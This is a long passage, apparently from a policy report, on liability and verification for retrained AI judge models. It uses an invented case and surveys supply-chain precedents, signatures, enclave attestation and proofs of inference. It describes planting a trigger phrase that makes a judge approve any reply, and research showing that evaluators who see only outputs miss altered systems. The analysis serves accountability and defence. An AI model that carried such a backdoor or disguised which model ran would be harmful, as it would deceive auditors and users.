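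The woman suffered physical harm, so that limit would not bar her claim. But reasonable care would have prevented her injury, so retraining a judge for warmth is not much like using dynamite. Porcaro's version might also not cover the laboratory, because it would make a model's host and its user jointly liable, and the company hosted J2 itself.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because strict liability may discourage developers from releasing models that benefit other people. Suppose J prevents $5 million of injuries a year in other firms' products and causes $200,000 of injuries that no reasonable care could avoid. The laboratory gives J away, so it receives none of the $5 million. If strict liability made it pay the $200,000, it would have a good reason to withhold J. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for those injuries. Kahn (2026) also warns in *Strict liability is gaining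 traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source AI.

This objection to strict liability is strong for a laboratory that publishes a free judge but much weaker for the companion company, which collects subscriptions, chooses the safeguards and can include the cost of injuries in its price. A legislature could impose strict liability on commercial deployers and leave free providers under negligence. This approach would still require a workable insurance market. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for firms that deploy AI agents would impede deployment if those firms had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

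The Senate proposals of autumn 2026 would do little for the woman. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Before introducing it, Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so this is not strict liability. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, however, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

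Other senators were discussing a duty of care. Under that plan, the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could override AB 316.

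Courts could make negligence claims easier without these bills. Ramakrishnan proposes that when an AI model has clearly malfunctioned, the injured person should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine might qualify. The woman could then bring the conversation and her medical records before a jury in her case against the company, even if her lawyers never obtained J2. She would still need more evidence against the laboratory, because the chatbot's malfunction doesn't show which firm's training caused it.

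Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A laboratory that never tested how J responds to retraining can still be liable, since a jury can decide that it should have known of the danger, but the family has less evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government or independent experts need the power to check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

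## Precedents from software supply chains

Lawsuits usually begin after someone is hurt, but software developers have long experience of dealing with flaws before then. Most commercial programs contain free components from outside developers, so a flaw in one component can endanger thousands of products. Customs, and more recently laws, have developed about who must find, announce and repair such flaws.

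### Log4Shell and the duty to patch

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2013 they accepted an outsider's contribution that let Log4j look up data on other servers. As a result, an attacker who got the right line of text into a program's log could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. Nobody reported the flaw, known as Log4Shell, until an engineer at Alibaba wrote to Apache on 24 November 2021.

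According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), Apache's volunteers worked on a fix for the Log4j flaw in public view, as open-source projects often do. By 9 December people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, and Apache released the fix a day later. Within five days of the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

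Apache could publish a fix for Log4j but couldn't install it on users' systems. Apache had no list of users, so companies had to search their own systems for Log4j, which was often buried inside other suppliers' software. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response.

Users of the software also faced legal pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission (2022) warned that companies that failed to find and patch Log4j might be breaking the law. It pointed to Equifax, which had agreed to pay $700 million after leaving a known flaw unpatched and exposing the data of 147 million people. That flaw was in Struts, another free Apache component, whose volunteer developers paid nothing. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a focused expert review in 2013 could have caught Log4Shell, but that Log4j's volunteer developers had no resources for one.

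This division of duties suits a retrained judge fairly well. If the laboratory learned that light retraining makes J's medical verdicts less reliable, it could announce the problem, but only the companies that had retrained J could check and repair their versions. A laboratory with paid staff would have less excuse than Apache's volunteers for skipping the review.

J2 would be much harder to repair than Log4j. Log4j's users could install an upgrade or, as a stopgap, delete the one file that contained the flawed feature. J2 has no single file like that to delete, and correcting J would not fix J2. The company would have to repeat its retraining from the new version of J, test the result, and then retrain the chatbot, whose weights would still reflect J2's preferences. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, even though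 a free upgrade was available.

Announcing a flaw can also help attackers. Apache decided that Log4Shell affected too many users to keep it secret while they prepared. The laboratory would face the same difficulty if it discovered a phrase that made J approve any reply. A warning that retraining damages J's medical verdicts is less dangerous to publish, since anyone who wants a harmful judge can already reverse J's scores.

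### The XZ Utils backdoor

Unlike Log4Shell, the flaw in XZ Utils was deliberate. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping its maintainer, Lasse Collin, and gained the authority to publish new versions. Two of those versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long.

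In *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*, Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues (2024) urged users to stop using both backdoored versions of xz immediately. The person using the name Jia Tan, which is probably false, disappeared and left Collin to clean up. Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) published clean versions two months later.

The working backdoor was only in the packaged archives that people downloaded. TechTarget reports that the malicious code was missing from Git, which holds the project's public source code. According to Larhzu, Git did contain some of the malicious files, but they were harmless without trigger code that was never there. Jia Tan's signatures on the archives were genuine, so checking them would have confirmed who made the archives without revealing the backdoor.

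A judge could be attacked in a similar way. A trusted contributor could slip comparisons into J's training data that teach it to approve any reply containing a secret phrase, and the laboratory would publish the result as its own. J2 is different because the company was free to modify J and wasn't trying to plant anything. But testing the published J doesn't test J2, the judge that approved the woman's reply, just as inspecting XZ's public source didn't mean inspecting the files people would install.

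### A modified browser and its name

A dispute over the Firefox web browser is a precedent for the company's advertisement, "97% of replies rated safe by J". Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, distributed Mozilla's Firefox with its own changes, many of them security fixes for older versions. It used the Firefox name but not the official logo, because the logo's licence didn't let people modify and share it freely. In 2006 Mozilla told Debian to use the name and logo together or not at all, and to submit its changes for approval.

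Debian refused, partly because it wanted to repair old versions without waiting for permission. It kept its modified code and renamed the browser Iceweasel. In 2016 Mozilla accepted that Debian's changes did not harm the browser's quality, and Debian returned to the name Firefox, ending the dispute without a court case.

Mozilla's concern was reasonable, since users who found a fault in Debian's version would have blamed Mozilla. The laboratory has a stronger complaint because J2 is much worse than J on the medical pairs, whereas Debian's users got nearly the same browser. If the company had advertised "97% of replies rated safe by J2, our own version of J", customers would have learned little about safety, but the woman's family would at least have known which judge to ask about.

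The dispute's outcome suggests a workable rule for AI judges. The laboratory could let modifiers keep J's name if their versions pass a fixed set of tests, including the medical pairs, and require a new name otherwise. Everyone would still be free to retrain J. But the rule would be harder to enforce than Mozilla's, because Mozilla could read the changes Debian published, whereas the laboratory doesn't know that J2 exists.

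### Bills of materials and build records

Log4Shell increased interest in the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. A company with accurate SBOMs should be able to search them for a flawed component in minutes. But the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The lists described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers.

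Two formats for software bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software, now cover AI models. CycloneDX, maintained by the security nonprofit OWASP, added a machine-learning version in June 2023. Its contents include the model's architecture, training configuration, datasets and performance (Garberding, 2026). SPDX 3.0, a format from the Linux Foundation, has similar sections for models and datasets.

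A bill of materials lists what is in a product, and a build record describes how it was made. In-toto is a tool that lets a project's owner specify the steps for producing a program and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, so a user can check that nobody swapped a file between steps. SLSA, a related standard, grades such records. Level 1 requires that a record exist, level 2 requires that a hosted build service create and sign it, and level 3 requires that the service also prevent the people running the build from forging it. If XZ Utils had required an independent service to build its archives from the public source, Jia Tan would have found it much harder to add anything at the packaging stage.

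Using the invented details from the running case, the two records for J2 might contain:

| Record | Entry | Content for J2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Name, maker and hash | J2, the companion company, c07b… |
| Bill of materials | Ancestors | J (hash 4e1a…) from the laboratory, and J's base model |
| Bill of materials | Dataset | 20,000 comparisons of companion-chat replies, with the file's hash |
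| Bill of materials | Performance | 74% on 1,000 medical pairs |
| Bill of materials | Decision threshold | The cut-off recommended for J, not rechecked |
| Build record | Inputs | The files for J and the comparisons, identified by hash |
| Build record | Process | Training software and version, settings, and the machine that ran it |
| Build record | Output | The file for J2, hash c07b… |

Neither format has a standard entry for who chose the new values or which verdicts flipped. The company could put both in a free-text field, but software that searches thousands of records would probably miss them.

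The chatbot needs its own records, which should cover both of J2's roles. As a live filter, J2 is a component and should appear in the chatbot's bill of materials. As a source of training scores, it is more like a compiler, which shapes a program without being shipped in it. A list of shipped components would omit a judge used only in training, but a build record would let investigators find it if the company recorded every model used in training.

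Neither record would show that J2 was safe. An SLSA level depends only on the record, so the company could reach the highest level with a judge that approved every reply. Outsiders would also struggle to check the record by repeating the training. Developers can make many ordinary programs build identically every time, but training a large model twice on the same data often gives slightly different weights, and therefore a different hash.

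### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has turned several of these customs into law. It sets security rules for software and connected devices that firms supply commercially. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

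How much a party owes depends mainly on whether it makes money from the software. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance from July. Applied to judges, and assuming that a judge counts as software, the roles would be roughly as follows:

| Party | Likely status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A person who publishes a free judge and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act | None |
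| An organisation that maintains a free judge for commercial use without earning money from it | Open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, and reports of attacks |
| A company that sells a companion app for people's phones | Manufacturer | A risk assessment, checks on components, security fixes for usually at least five years, and reports of attacks |
| A company that offers its chatbot only through a website | Usually outside the Act | None |

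Apache would probably be a steward under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act wouldn't cover Collin, because he is an individual who gives XZ Utils away. The European Commission confirms that stewards can't receive administrative fines. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS.

The steward category covers organisations that give a project sustained support. A laboratory that kept fixing J after publishing it would take on duties, while one that ignored J might have none. The duties are light, but they still create an odd incentive not to maintain J.

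As under the Product Liability Directive, a firm could argue that an AI judge's weights aren't software. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes software as computer code, either a processor's instructions or the source code behind them, whereas weights are numbers that other code uses. The same draft treats a firm that sells an operating system and gives away libraries for it as a steward of those libraries if it doesn't make money from them. A chip maker could argue the same about its free judges. It might then be a steward under this Act but fully liable as a manufacturer under the directive.

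If the company sells its chatbot as a phone app, the Act probably covers the servers the app needs to work, including J2 when it is used as a filter. The Act probably doesn't cover J2 when it is used as a training tool, since, according to Orrick, a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build and test software, don't count as part of the product.

The Act's duty to check components is the most useful part for judges. Its recitals list checks a manufacturer might make, including reviewing a component's update history, searching public databases of known flaws and running extra security tests. The duty also covers free components. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must fix it, tell whoever maintains the component and, where applicable, share the fix. A similar duty for judges would help the laboratory learn how J behaves after retraining.

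The existing duty is enough for some dangers. CMS reports that researchers found about 100 models on one large repository that run malicious code when loaded. A manufacturer that built one of them into its product without checking would clearly be at fault.

The Act concerns security, so it does much less about J2's medical verdicts. Anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, and CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of substantial modification. That seems too broad for an AI judge. The tests in the recitals resemble those in the Product Liability Directive, but the relevant risk is to cybersecurity, and J2 isn't necessarily easier to attack than J. The case would be different if the retraining had made J2 easier to fool with carefully chosen text.

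The reporting duty also covers only security problems. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix. It must also report severe security incidents. Nobody attacked the companion chatbot, so the company would not have to report that a customer had gone to hospital.

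Even where the duty applies, the deadline starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The EU's reporting website doesn't record when that happens for exploited flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so firms need their own evidence of when they knew. A reporting rule for AI judges would have to avoid rewarding companies that never looked for problems. The Act partly addresses this for security flaws by requiring manufacturers to test their products regularly.

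### Modified aircraft and altered drugs

Regulators of aircraft and medicines worry about all the effects of a modification, including those unrelated to attackers. Williams and colleagues describe both regulatory systems in an appendix.

No one can use an aircraft commercially in the US or the EU without a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test both the new part and how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate.

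The companion company most needed a rule like aviation's requirement to test the whole aircraft. Such a rule would have required the company to show that J2's other verdicts, including the medical ones, were still sound.

Drug regulation works in a similar way. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer only has to notify the regulator of a minor change to an approved drug, but needs approval before making a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that copies a drug must show that its version is equivalent to the original. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who modify an AI model could likewise have to ensure that it matches the original's results on safety tests.

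Aircraft modification and generic drug approval both depend on things that AI judges lack. An aircraft modifier starts from a design that a regulator has certified, but no regulator approved J. Drug companies also have an agreed measure of equivalence. For most generic pills, the 90% confidence interval for average absorption, relative to the original, must lie between 80% and 125%. There is no agreed limit on how many medical verdicts a retrained judge may get wrong.

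Food law offers a less demanding approach that does not require an approved original. Under EU rules, a food business must be able to name the firm that supplied each product and the firms it supplied. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could be required to record which model they started from and how they changed it. An investigator could then trace J2 back to J. Tracing forward from J would also require the laboratory to know who had downloaded it, which would end anonymous downloads.

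### Why a change of values is not a vulnerability

Almost everyone except the attackers wanted Log4Shell fixed. Engineers agreed it was a flaw, analysts gave it the maximum severity score of 10, and it was listed in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. But a modifier who changes a judge's values usually wants the change, may have good reasons for it, and would not install a patch that reversed it. For example, a support forum for people who self-harm might retrain J to allow frank conversation that the original J would have blocked. Each verdict allowing such conversation would fail the laboratory's original tests.

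The companion company made J2 warmer on purpose and worse at medical advice by accident. The software precedents apply much better to the accident than to the deliberate change:

| Practice | Worse medical verdicts | Preference for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that sells the product checks its components | Applies fully | Applies, but a check can't settle whether warmth is desirable |
| The modified version gets a new name | Applies fully | Applies fully |
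| An inventory identifies the original and the changes | Applies, if it includes test results | Applies, if it states who chose the values |
| Users install a patch | Possible, but the company must retrain both J2 and the chatbot | Doesn't apply, because the company wants the change |
| A public register lists and scores the flaw | Possible once there are agreed tests | Doesn't apply, because there is no agreement that it is a flaw |

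A modifier could separate intended changes from defects by declaring, before retraining, which verdicts it means to alter. It would then test whether all other verdicts remain equivalent to the original's, as a drug company does after changing a formula. The forum could declare that it would permit frank talk about self-harm, and critics could openly dispute that choice. The companion company would have declared only affectionate replies, so the 200 new medical failures would have counted as defects under its own declaration.

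A careless firm could still write a declaration broad enough to cover almost anything, such as "all conversations about wellbeing". Somebody would also have to choose the tests for whatever the declaration doesn't cover, and small companies could hardly afford a new set of tests each time. The Cyber Resilience Act offers one possible model. It allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes to vouch for the security of free components, and the companies that use a component can help pay for its assessment. Several firms that build on J could share the cost of a medical test in the same way, and each could then run it on its own version.

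## Signatures, attestation and proofs that show which judge was used

A shared medical test protects customers only if a company uses the same judge that passed it. The companion company advertised J's verdicts but ran J2, and nobody outside the company could tell. An investigator would want to know whether the judge on the company's servers is the file the laboratory released, whether that judge produced the verdict on the chatbot's reply, and whether anyone altered the verdict afterwards. Cryptography can help answer each of these questions, but no single tool answers all three.

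### Hashes, signatures and logs

The basic tool is the hash, a short code that changes whenever a file does. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. If the laboratory publishes J's hash, anyone with a copy of J can check whether it is exact.

But an attacker who replaces J on a download site could also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The laboratory creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It signs the hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, so it shows who vouched for the file. It doesn't show that the file is safe. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored versions of XZ Utils were genuine.

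A signature is also poor protection against the person who holds the key. The company could sign the score J2 gave to every reply, then change one score after the injury and sign it again. An append-only log makes this detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if the company changes an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. To hide the change, the company would have to rewrite every later entry as well. An outsider who had kept a copy of the latest hash could detect even that, because the rewritten log would produce a different hash.

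Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets the operator prove that an entry is present without handing over the whole log. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. But a log can't correct an entry that was false when the company wrote it, or supply one that the company never wrote.

### What a signature shows about J2

A judge usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Signing each file separately would let someone mix files from different versions. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format that prevents this. The publisher lists every file with its hash, then signs the whole list once. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers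 can sign with company certificates, their own keys, or a service called Sigstore, so they don't have to manage long-term keys if they choose the last option.

NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 for all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check one, a user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a single command. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model, because someone could swap the files after the download.

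Suppose the laboratory had signed J, and an investigator ran the check on the files from the company's server. The check would fail, because J2's weights have the hash c07b… and the signed list gives 4e1a…. The investigator would learn only that the judge was not J. The check would also fail if the company had just compressed J to run it faster. To find out what had changed, the investigator would still need to compare the two judges' weights and verdicts.

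The company could add its own signature to J2. CoSAI recommends a new signature after any fine-tuning. It describes three kinds of claim a firm can sign: that a file has a certain hash, that the firm made it by a certain process from certain inputs, or that it has a certain property, such as a test score. Signed claims of all three kinds would tie J2 to the company, to J and to the 20,000 comparisons.

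The company could also sign a lie, such as a claim that J2 passes J's medical tests. CoSAI's remedy is for users to stop trusting a firm that signs false claims. The signed lie would be useful evidence in court, because the company could hardly deny having made it.

CoSAI goes too far, however, when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". J's signature would help the laboratory prove that it released J and not J2. It would be no defence if the laboratory knew that light retraining spoils J's medical verdicts and hadn't warned anyone. If J itself were defective, the signature would prove that the laboratory had released it.

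A signature also does not show which judge a company runs. The company could keep a signed copy of J on its server, pass every check, and still send the chatbot's replies to J2.

### Why outputs can't settle which judge ran

Verdicts can sometimes show whether J was the judge, because J is public and returns a number. If the company stored the conversation and the score, anyone could run J on the same text. A very different result would show that J hadn't produced the stored score. A tiny difference would prove little, since the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. A matching score is weaker evidence, because another judge might agree with J on that reply. The woman's family has no score to compare and knows only that the reply got through.

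Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove a general limit on tests that look only at outputs. Let A be the original system and B an altered one. For each input x, the total variation distance TV(A(x), B(x)) measures how differently they respond. It is 0 if they give the same outputs with the same probabilities, and 1 if their outputs never overlap. Let ε be the average of this distance over the kind of inputs that the test uses. Then for any test based on N independent samples:

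|P(test reports an alteration, given B) − P(test reports an alteration, given A)| ≤ N × ε

The left-hand side is the test's advantage over guessing. Suppose J and J2 return only "safe" or "unsafe", and disagree on one reply in 1,000 in everyday chat. Then ε is 0.001, and a test on 50 replies has an advantage of at most 0.05. If the test wrongly flags J 5% of the time, it flags J2 at most 10% of the time. Someone who can rerun J and look for any difference would detect J2 only 4.9% of the time with 50 replies, and would need about 3,000 replies to detect it 95% of the time.

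If ε is zero, no number of samples is enough. If ε is above zero, the second half of the theorem guarantees that some test will work with a number of samples at most proportional to 1/ε².

The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal. On the invented medical pairs, J and J2 disagree 220 times in 1,000, so ε is 0.22, and ten pairs would expose the difference 92% of the time. But an investigator would first have to suspect the medical verdicts, and would also need a way to query the company's judge, which customers lack because they can only talk to the chatbot.

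Su and colleagues also tested how well evaluators notice alterations in practice. Their benchmark, DIB-Bench, treats an AI system as six parts, including the model, its written instructions and the software that handles its output. They altered one part at a time and collected 7,560 scored examples, including some from unaltered systems. Evaluators that saw only the outputs accepted most of the altered systems' answers:

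| Evaluator | Answers accepted from original systems | Answers accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are less able to detect alterations. A better judge is better at recognising a correct answer, and the altered systems usually gave correct answers. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, because stronger judges also accepted more answers from the original systems. The gap between original and altered systems was 9.0 points for the fixed rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. None of the three came close to telling the systems apart, but the gap did not shrink steadily as the judges got stronger.

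Telling GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help it distinguish altered systems from the originals. It flagged 54.0% of the original systems' outputs and 52.6% of the outputs from systems with altered instructions. One altered system made all the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test, but 81% of its outputs on a separate set of 58 questions were harmful.

Fingerprinting, a more specialised method, identifies a model by its answers to questions that different models tend to answer differently. With 40 such questions, Su and colleagues identified the model 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A match is therefore a useful lead but weak proof of which model was used. Two models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though one had more than four times as many parameters as the other. Fingerprinting also can't detect a change that leaves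 the model itself unchanged, such as a new written policy for a judge like gpt-oss-safeguard.

Comparing hashes worked much better. Su and colleagues listed each system's declared parts with their hashes, and checking against this list caught every alteration in the main test without examining any outputs. The check also raised false alarms for a reworded instruction and a minor software update, neither of which changed any of the system's decisions. It missed changes to anything that wasn't on the list, including one that altered 77.5% of the outputs.

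For a judge, the list should cover the weights, the written policy, the cut-off and the software that acts on the verdict. If the company had used J unchanged but lowered the cut-off, a list covering only J's weights would still have matched, even though unsafe replies got through.

All this assumes that whoever reads the hashes from the running system reports them honestly. The company controls its own servers, so it could report J's hash while running J2.

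### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor can produce a report, called an attestation, of which software and model the enclave ran. It signs the attestation with a key that the owner can't extract.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for language models. Applied to a judge that filters a chatbot's replies, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

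1. The processor starts the enclave from a published software image, hashes the image and signs the hash. The signed statement includes a fresh random number from the checker (which could be the customer's app), so that the company can't reuse an old statement.
2. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the hash matches the published software, and that the random number is the one it sent.
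3. The company loads the judge's weights in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them and computes their hash.
4. The enclave runs the judge on the reply and signs a record that joins the hash of the judge, the text it read and the verdict.

If the company loaded J2, the record would contain J2's hash. The company couldn't put J's hash on a verdict from J2 without breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in the published software.

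Schnabl and colleagues designed the prototype mainly for safety tests. An auditor loads confidential test questions and a developer loads a confidential model, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result in a log. When the developer later offers the model to the public, each reply can carry a signed link to that result. In the running case, the judge would be part of the test software, so the record behind "97% of replies rated safe by J" would have shown that the grader wasn't J.

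The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use a computer's main processor, not a graphics processor (GPU):

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

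The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processor cores. Schnabl and colleagues also report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the cores without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

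Memory limits forced them to compress the model, and a compressed judge has a different hash and may give different verdicts. Their solution is to compress the model inside an enclave too, and have the enclave sign a record linking the two versions' hashes. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. The company could then retrain J inside an enclave and receive a signed record that J2 came from J and those 20,000 comparisons. This would be much stronger evidence than a parent field that nobody checks or a build record that the company wrote itself.

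*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for an AI judge that helps a public agency score grant proposals. The agency keeps the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the rubric it had approved. In Bicakci's design, the enclave signs a bundle for each proposal. The bundle contains the time and the model's output, along with hashes of the original proposal, the cleaned-up text that the model read, and the model with its rubric. An appeals body can check the bundle without revealing the rubric to the applicant.

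The bundle should include the rubric because a hash of the weights alone would not show a change of policy. The input is just as important. Suppose the companion company had sent its judge only the chatbot's reply, "You know yourself best", without the woman's message about her medicine. The reply looks harmless on its own, so even J might have passed it. A record with only the judge's hash and the verdict would not show that her message was missing.

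Bicakci claims only that attestation shows that the declared model and rubric processed the declared input, and says it "does not certify that the model made a good decision". J2 would still have let the harmful reply through even if its verdict had been attested.

Attestation also requires trust in the maker of the chip. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including some that use physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers so that each user can choose which maker to trust, but then a single broken enclave could leak the confidential model. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

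The attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. If J marked a reply as unsafe and the company's other software sent it anyway, the attestation would still be genuine, but the customer would not be protected. The software that blocks replies would also have to run inside an enclave.

### How a proof of inference works

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) replaces trust in the chip with mathematics. The company first publishes a commitment to its judge, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each verdict it can then prove this statement:

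y = F(W, x), where W is the set of weights fixed by the commitment

Here x is the text to be judged, F is the model's calculation and y is the verdict. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

A checker can confirm the proof without repeating the billions of multiplications behind the verdict. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main method, sumcheck. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. Sumcheck lets the company prove the total of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the company sends a simple polynomial and the checker replies with a random number. A company that began with a false total would have to keep sending false polynomials to stay consistent. Two different simple polynomials agree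 at very few points, so a random number almost always exposes the error.

In practice, nobody has to be online to send the random numbers, because both sides can compute them by hashing the proof so far. For steps that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the company shows that each input-output pair it used appears in a table of correct answers.

A proof of which judge was used takes little computation to check but a lot to produce, because it must account for every intermediate value in the model. These proof methods also work on whole numbers, whereas AI models normally use rounded decimals, so the company would have to run a whole-number version of its judge.

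### How the cost has fallen

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, a measure that helps compare models of different sizes.

Solberg (2026) reports that Sable, using one GPU, proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B on a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and on four such sequences in 253 seconds, or 0.7 and 0.5 picoseconds per parameter per token. Solberg reports that this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the improvement comes from a newer GPU. Xia and colleagues list a similar result from the vendor Attestable (unconnected with the enclave prototype), which proved Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second, or about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token.

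Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as joint work with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions. The team tested it on a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one GPU. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that a previous system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick's output. At about 110 tokens per second,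 FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

FlashProve-Next, by independent researcher Liang Song, builds on the same idea. It lets the provider run its usual model instead of the whole-number version, then proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation within a margin for rounding. Song's most complete results so far are for small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time.

| System | Model | Proving time | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Hides the weights |
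|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 30 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.5 to 0.7 | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | 0.5 to 0.6 | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one sampled proof | Not comparable | Designed to, but Song lists part of the proof of this as open for the fastest version |

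Suppose J2 has 32 billion parameters and reads 1,000 tokens of conversation to reach a verdict. At 0.6 picoseconds, the proof takes

32 × 10⁹ parameters × 1,000 tokens × 0.6 × 10⁻¹² seconds = 19.2 seconds

A single proof might take somewhat longer, because these rates depend partly on proving several requests together. FlashProve, for example, reaches full speed when proving 24 requests at a time, which takes nearly four minutes. That is too slow for a live filter, so the company would send the reply first and prove the verdict later.

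Solberg estimates that a proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about 1.6 cents for this verdict. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, proving every verdict would cost roughly $16,000 a day, and proving a random 1% of them would cost roughly $160.

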